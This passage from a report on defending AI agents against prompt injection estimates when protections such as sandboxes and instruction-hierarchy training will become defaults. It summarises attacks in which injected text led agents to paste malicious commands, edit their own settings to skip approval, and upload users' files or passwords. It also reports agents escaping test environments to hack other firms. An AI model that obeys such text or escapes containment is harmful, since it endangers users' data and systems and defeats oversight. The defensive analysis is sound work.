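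Covering all of an agent's actions is harder than covering all of its users. In an attack called AI ClickFix, a web page got an agent to click a button that secretly copied a malicious command. Instructions on the page then led the agent to open a terminal and paste the command. Each step looks ordinary, and a defence that monitors only the browser or only the terminal misses the connection between the steps.

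Browser agents pose a further difficulty because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is of little use, since one click may open a menu and another may send money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. It catches an action however the agent performed it, but it relies on the website's developers to explain what each request does, so its coverage grows only as fast as developers provide those explanations.

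### The case for reusing security principles

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agent developers should still build on operating-system security. Training a model to resist attacks helps but sometimes fails, so they want ordinary code to enforce fixed rules at several layers around the model. As evidence they cite 11 real attacks on agents. By their account, all 11 broke the rule that information should flow only where someone has authorised it, and in six the agent had more access than its task required.

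In one of the attacks, an injected prompt told Amp, a coding agent, to edit its own settings file so that malicious commands would run without approval. Making the file read-only for the agent would have stopped this, even if nobody recognised the prompt as malicious. Codex already protects its settings this way.

The main objection, which Christodorescu and colleagues take seriously, is that a model is not a program with a fixed specification. A canary check has an exact definition of a violation, which is a change in the stored value, but for an agent the definition depends on the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and comment that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs only to read it.

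The developer of a phone app can declare in advance which permissions the app needs, but a general-purpose agent has no such developer, only a user who may know nothing about security. Someone or something has to work out the agent's permissions from a one-sentence request, when the agent may already have read untrusted text. Clearing the conversation before each new request would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned.

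A model also enforces a rule only some of the time. If 1% of attacks get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Address randomization also works by chance and still became a default, so occasional failure alone doesn't rule out a model-level defence. But randomization relies on a number that the attacker can't influence, and each extra bit halves the chance of a correct guess. A model's 1% failure rate is an average over the attacks in a test, and a real attacker can search for wording that works nearly every time, as Nasr and colleagues did.

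Even a model that never obeyed instructions in outside text could be manipulated. For example, a tool's description might include misleading usage examples, and the model could copy the wrong settings from them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that data will always influence a model that acts on it.

The objection is strongest against defences whose rules depend on the task. A sandbox can block writes outside the project folder whatever the user asked for, just as a canary works in any program whatever the program does. This helps explain why Codex has its sandbox on by default while FIDES, which needs someone to label data and write rules for each tool, is still optional. It also suggests that the old principles will reach products first as crude limits on files, networks and settings.

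### Champions and the supply of defences

A defence for agents needs a champion as much as a kernel patch does. In *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post, a security practitioner with more than 20 years' experience recalls that having one or two security champions greatly improved a development team's chances of success, and that the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation produced was whether its leaders rewarded security work. This is one person's experience, but it fits the Linux cases, where work on kernel protections sped up once companies paid developers to do it.

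A champion's work also continues after release because the agent's underlying model changes. StackGuard's developers had to rewrite their patch twice as GCC changed, and agent developers may replace the model several times a year. A new model can make a defence work better, as it did with FIDES, or worse, so somebody has to rerun the tests.

Researchers may have too little incentive to work on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Zhang attributes the imbalance to different standards for success. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, withstand attackers who adapt to it and keep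 the system useful.

The exact ratio deserves little weight because it depends heavily on which surveys one includes. Adding up Zhang's counts for each survey, without removing papers that several of them cite, gives 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 to 1. Two surveys have a large effect:

- Without one on attacks against models whose inner workings are hidden, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1.
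- Without one on defences with mathematical guarantees, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defences, it rises to 1.9 to 1.

None of the 16 surveys is about agents. The closest, on filters that stop people from misusing language models, cites more defences than attacks.

Zhang also discusses the opposing view that the field has enough defences and the bottleneck is turning them into products. A defence may slow a system down, make it less useful, or require changes to equipment and working habits, and another paper solves none of these problems. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap between research and practice at organisations like power and water companies. Researchers often test defences offline on models they can inspect, while the operators have old equipment they can't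 switch off, models that a vendor controls, and little time for testing.

Zhang accepts that translating research into products is part of the problem but says companies often keep their working defences private, so others can't examine or build on them. For agents, the evidence favours the translation view. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 proposed defences, yet very few designs of this kind are on by default in any product. But Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested, so many proposals weren't ready for use in products. Stronger tests, and the engineering work that makes a sound design usable, would help more than further papers of the same kind.

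### Incidents and the EU AI Act

Outside pressure could give companies a reason to pay for that work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the victims were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. The EU could open formal investigations as early as December.

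Like the Meltdown flaw, these incidents give developers a specific failure to prevent. They concern how companies contain agents during testing, so they mainly create pressure for stronger sandboxes and network limits. They are a weaker argument for a defence such as FIDES, which deals with injected text. An incident also creates no legal duty by itself, and it is unclear whether existing law covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act reaches.

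Where the AI Act does apply, the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, not to developers who only build agents on someone else's model.

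The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward classifying it as posing "systemic risk". The model's provider must then assess and manage its risks, including those from its use in agents. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and does not prescribe a sandbox or any other default.

Two other parts of the AI Act matter less here. Agents that deal with people must make clear that they are AI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, but this doesn't stop an injection. The Act also sets stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed many of these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

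### The secure-by-default rule and buyers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer to requiring default protections. From 11 December 2027, software and connected devices sold in the EU must have a "secure by default configuration". Manufacturers must also use suitable exploit mitigations, and protect commands and settings from changes the user has not authorised, such as the one made in the attack on Amp. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

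These requirements do not specify particular protections, and what they demand depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A company could therefore argue that a classifier makes its agent secure enough without a sandbox. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's July 2026 guidance limits such arguments. Manufacturers cannot set the acceptable risk according to cost or commercial strategy. They must also test regularly, and repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. A company that relied on AgentDojo's fixed attacks every year would probably fall short. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law.

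The rule will cover only some agents. It applies to software that people install, so it probably covers Codex and Claude Code on a user's computer, along with any remote service that the manufacturer runs and the program needs in order to work. It usually wouldn't cover an agent that people use only through a website. It also wouldn't cover free open-source software that nobody makes money from, which may exempt OpenClaw, the agent with the fewest default protections of those compared earlier. A company that sells a product containing such software is still responsible for its own product.

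Software already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its maker substantially modifies it. Agents gain new abilities so often that they may not stay exempt for long, although the guidance does not require the maker to bring the whole product up to standard after such a change.

So far, only the reporting duty binds manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products sold before that date, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty could give regulators a better record of attacks on agents, but it doesn't require anyone to turn on a protection.

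The Cyber Resilience Act lets companies and public bodies set stricter requirements than its own for what they buy, and EU governments must consider its security requirements in their own purchases. The Act does not oblige any buyer to demand protection against prompt injection, but a large customer could agree to buy only if the sandbox is on and employees can't turn it off. That might get a vendor to act sooner than a law that takes effect in a year.

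So far, vendors have had little reason to expect the market to punish poor security. *Security Mindset* notes that the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, yet its share price soon recovered. Buyers who care about safety will often have to test agents themselves, because vendors publish little about how safe their agents are.

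## Estimating when an agent defence could become a default

A buyer who wants a protection turned on by default can demand it or wait, and the history of exploit mitigations gives a rough idea of how long the wait might be. All ranges and probabilities below are this report's own estimates.

### The method

1. Name the defence and the product. "Sandboxes for agents" is too vague, because Codex has one on by default and Claude Code doesn't.
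2. Write down the four dates (prototype, available, default, covered) and leave blank any that the defence hasn't reached.
3. Choose a few historical cases that resemble the defence in who had to act and how much other software had to change. Include a failure if one fits.
4. Take the shortest and longest lags among them and count forward from the prototype. If the defence is already available, count only the time the old cases took to get from available to default. Drop any case that took less time than has already passed.
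5. Adjust the range for specific differences, and write each one down. Otherwise an adjustment can justify any answer.
6. List the events that would change the estimate, and redo it when one happens.

Step 4 matters because protections often became defaults soon after they were available. Of the nine that were adopted, four became a default within a year. Address randomization took 19 months, non-executable memory 21, memory tagging 23 and stack canaries 30. seL4 took just over ten years.

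### Two tests on the past

In 2006, someone could have used the method to estimate when control-flow integrity would become a default. Three protections had become defaults by then, with lags of 3.8, 6.7 and 7.3 years. Adding these lags to the date of the 2005 prototype gives a range of 2009 to 2013. Microsoft turned on its version in November 2014, so the estimate would have been at least a year too early. The prototype's 16% overhead was a reason to expect a longer wait, but nobody had yet published the 10% rule of thumb. A forecast for Android would have been wrong by about five years.

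For page-table isolation, an estimate made in mid-2017 from the same three cases plus the nine years for control-flow integrity would have been early 2021 to mid-2026. Step 5 would have moved the estimate earlier, perhaps to 2019, because only the kernel had to change. Linux merged page-table isolation in December 2017. Outsiders could not have foreseen that in mid-2017 because Meltdown was still secret, but Hansen's patches and their unusually quick review at the end of October gave anyone following step 6 a reason to redo the estimate.

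The method's estimate was wrong both times. Two cases can't establish an error rate, especially since these two are unusual in opposite ways, but they suggest that the range from step 4 is too narrow and leaves out emergencies. Most of the estimates below are therefore wider than the historical cases alone would give. Each final range is meant to have about a two-in-three chance of containing the true date, provided the event happens at all.

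### A sandbox in Claude Code

The nearest precedents are competing products. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex on 16 April 2025, and its built-in prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), already mentioned a sandbox. According to OpenAI's early documentation, the default mode asked the user before every file change and nearly every command, and the sandbox was the safeguard for a mode that didn't ask. By 9 November, agents in the sandbox had no outgoing network access by default, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). The sandbox itself may have become the default by then, which would put the lag at seven months or less.

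*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared four popular coding agents in October 2026. The sandbox was on in Codex and in Cursor's recommended mode, and off in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still lists it as off by default. Codex and page-table isolation are therefore poor guides, since both became defaults sooner. Address randomization, non-executable memory and canaries are better guides. Each already worked somewhere, but turning it on for everyone could break existing programs. They took 19 to 30 months to become defaults. If Claude Code's sandbox takes as long, it will become a default between May 2027 and April 2028.

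Some differences favour an earlier date. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which benefits users. Two competitors have shown that developers will accept a sandbox, and the EU's secure-by-default rule takes effect in December 2027. But auto mode already spares users most prompts, and the sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows. The estimate is that the sandbox will become a default between early 2027 and the end of 2029. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that it never will, because Anthropic relies on the classifier instead or moves the whole agent somewhere safer.

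The estimate for Copilot would be later. GitHub (2026) added a sandbox, off by default, to the Copilot app in September 2026. If it takes the same 19 to 30 months to be turned on by default, that would happen between April 2028 and March 2029.

A native Windows sandbox would bring the Claude Code estimate forward, as would evidence that large customers insist on sandboxes. Since October, GitHub has let companies require Copilot's sandbox and set limits that their developers can't loosen (GitHub, 2026). If many companies do so without trouble, vendors will have less reason to fear turning sandboxes on by default.

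A sandbox will take longer to cover everything an agent does than to become a default. Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox. Data can also leak through connections that a sandbox permits. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the agent must contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic has since added a check that rejects any key except the session's own.

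### Instruction-hierarchy training at OpenAI

Training models to rank instructions by their source became a default in about three months. The Decoder dates OpenAI's method to April 2024, and on 18 July OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which it called the first model in its API to use the method (Willison, 2024). Developers who chose the model got the protection automatically.

The training initially had little effect on common prompt injections, according to tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Willison (2024) reported four days later.

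A stronger version followed in March 2026. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions while another process kept generating new attacks. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but OpenAI reports that the model's win rate against the older o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

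The closest cases for this version are the first version (three months), auto mode (five months) and page-table isolation (eight months). Those intervals suggest it would become a default between June and November 2026, a period that has now passed. Some OpenAI model may already use the new training, since a vendor can add it without changing anything a customer sees. If none does, mid-2027 is a reasonable upper limit. The main reason for delay would be the drop in the chat comparisons, which a company competing for users won't ignore.

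The covered date is harder to estimate, and it needs a definition. One possible target is that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% after 100.

Among exploit mitigations, canaries in Ubuntu took eight years to go from default to covered, control-flow integrity in Windows took at most nine, and address randomization on Linux took eleven. Counting from July 2024, this gives a range of 2032 to 2035. Vendors replace their models several times a year and nobody has to recompile anything, so the range should start around 2027. But there may be an even chance that training alone never reaches the target, because a model has no exact test for which instructions to ignore.

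Training a model to rank instructions by source also does not prevent some attacks. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that asked Claude, among ordinary setup steps, to send stored passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, a better ranking of sources would not have stopped the attack, but blocking the connection to that address would have.

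Test results can also make coverage look better than it is. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier set of tests, supplies ready-made tool calls and results. A model can pass without choosing any actions itself, even though choosing actions is what matters for an agent.

### Data-flow tracking in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Like seL4, CaMeL and FIDES protect a system only if developers reorganize the rest of it. For FIDES, developers must supply labels, rules and a second model. Agent Framework is a good product to base the estimate on because it has offered FIDES as an experimental option since May 2026.

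seL4 took ten years to go from open source to a mass-produced car. Control-flow integrity on Android is another close case, because it too depends on every component taking part. Google turned it on for some components three to four years after LLVM had it. These two cases give a range of 2029 to 2036. PointGuard, which also required programmers to adapt the surrounding code, never became a default.

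Labelling a dozen tools is much less work than building the services NIO needed around seL4, and a language model can draft the labels. A person still has to check them, since one wrong label can let an attack through. General-purpose agents are a harder problem because they often have to change their plans. The estimate for Agent Framework is 2029 to 2037, with about one chance in three that the defence never becomes a default. Four of the thirteen protections in the earlier survival estimate were never adopted, and that sample probably contained too few failures.

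A product that only summarizes and answers email could gain a default agent defence between 2027 and 2030, because its developer can write the defence's rules in advance. Verified cryptography reached Firefox quickly partly because it had a similarly narrow function.

A safe way for agents to revise their plans would change the general estimate most. Xiang and colleagues propose letting a model approve plan changes if it sees only a structured description of each change, never the raw text that prompted it. If a system built this way withstood adaptive attacks, the estimated range could start a year or two earlier. A common MCP format for labels would also favour an earlier start. If Microsoft still calls FIDES experimental at the end of 2027, the range should move later.

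| Event | Counting from | Range from past cases | Estimate | Chance it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default in Claude Code | Oct 2025 | May 2027 to Apr 2028 | 2027 to 2029 | 1 in 4 |
| Newer instruction-hierarchy training in an OpenAI product | Mar 2026 | June to Nov 2026 | by mid-2027, perhaps already | 1 in 10 |
| Under 1% attack success after 100 attempts, from training alone, in any major model | July 2024 | 2032 to 2035 | 2027 to 2035 | 1 in 2 |
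| Data-flow tracking on by default in Agent Framework | May 2026 | 2029 to 2036 | 2029 to 2037 | 1 in 3 |

A serious incident would shorten some of these waits. Anthropic could then probably turn on its sandbox by default within two months, about as long as the kernel developers needed once they had Hansen's patches. An incident would speed up the adoption of data-flow tracking less, since many developers would still have to label their tools.

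### If the capability comes first

Anthropic's account of its own practice suggests how quickly agents gain access. About a year before writing *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026, its developers routinely gave Claude that much access. Anthropic expects the damage agents could do to keep growing with their abilities and access. In April 2026, it considered the model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, but expected releasing equally capable models to become acceptable as defenders secured important systems.

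These forecasts have no dates, but a change that takes one year will usually come before a default that takes three to eleven years. So for several years, many agents will probably have broad access to private data with nothing tracking where the data goes.

Companies could withhold the access until the defence is ready, but Anthropic doubts that this is sustainable in general. It writes that as agents take over work that once needed a whole team, the loss from not using them comes to outweigh the risk. There is also reason to expect companies to grant the access too soon. Bliss, Gordon and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Research Ecosystem for Secure Computing* that firms deciding how much to spend on security count their own losses from a breach and routinely ignore everyone else's.

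Partial access is more realistic. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't destroy the records, whatever text it reads. If the agent's environment contains no passwords, an injected prompt can't make the agent leak any. Both limits rule out some legitimate tasks, but existing software can enforce them.

A defence added late is also harder to turn on, because people already depend on what it blocks. Windows still lets many older 32-bit programs run without DEP. The best time to add a defence is therefore when a product is new. Anthropic put the first version of Claude Cowork entirely inside a virtual machine, partly because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. It later moved the part that communicates with the model outside, because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs stayed inside.

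### What a research team can do

Researchers can shorten the wait at several points, though none of these measures is certain to work.

The first is to publish the utility cost on real workloads. StackGuard's developers blamed its reputation for slowness on a rival team's unrepresentative test. A team with an agent defence should report how many tasks from real use still succeed, by type of task, before someone else publishes the worst case. Bliss and colleagues note that checking whether a system does its job is much easier than checking whether it is secure, so a product manager will see the lost tasks long before the prevented attacks. Good figures may not be enough, though. GCC's developers chose ProPolice over StackGuard because it fitted their compiler better.

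If the full defence is too burdensome to turn on by default, a weaker mode may be acceptable. Linux adopted address randomization this way in 2005, but the weak setting lasted a decade on 32-bit machines. Making the setting depend on the situation from the start helps. For example, according to OpenAI, Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control and lets the agent edit files in folders that have it.

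A prototype also needs someone to keep it working as the product changes. Hiroaki Etoh updated ProPolice for years after GCC's developers first turned it down, so OpenBSD could adopt it in 2002. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a report for the US National Science Foundation, says many transfers from research to practice failed because the teams didn't follow good development practice. It adds that companies may see an academic prototype and then write and ship their own version instead. That version may leave out the part that made the defence work, as the shell adaptation of CaMeL did. A research team can guard against that omission by supplying tests that fail when the part is missing.

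An owner inside the product can get a change into a release, which an outside team can't. FIDES came from Microsoft's own researchers and reached Agent Framework about a year after the paper. Outsiders can try to get the same advantage by placing a student with the product team. McDaniel and Koushanfar's report describes interns as an important bridge between universities and industry. Even with an owner inside the product, though, FIDES was still experimental and off by default six months after its release.

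Finally, a team can have working code ready before an incident, as the Graz group did with KAISER, but the incident may require a different defence. The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 gave companies a reason to improve sandboxes, but little reason to adopt CaMeL. A team can at least test its defence within days of each new attack's disclosure and publish the result, even when the defence would have failed.
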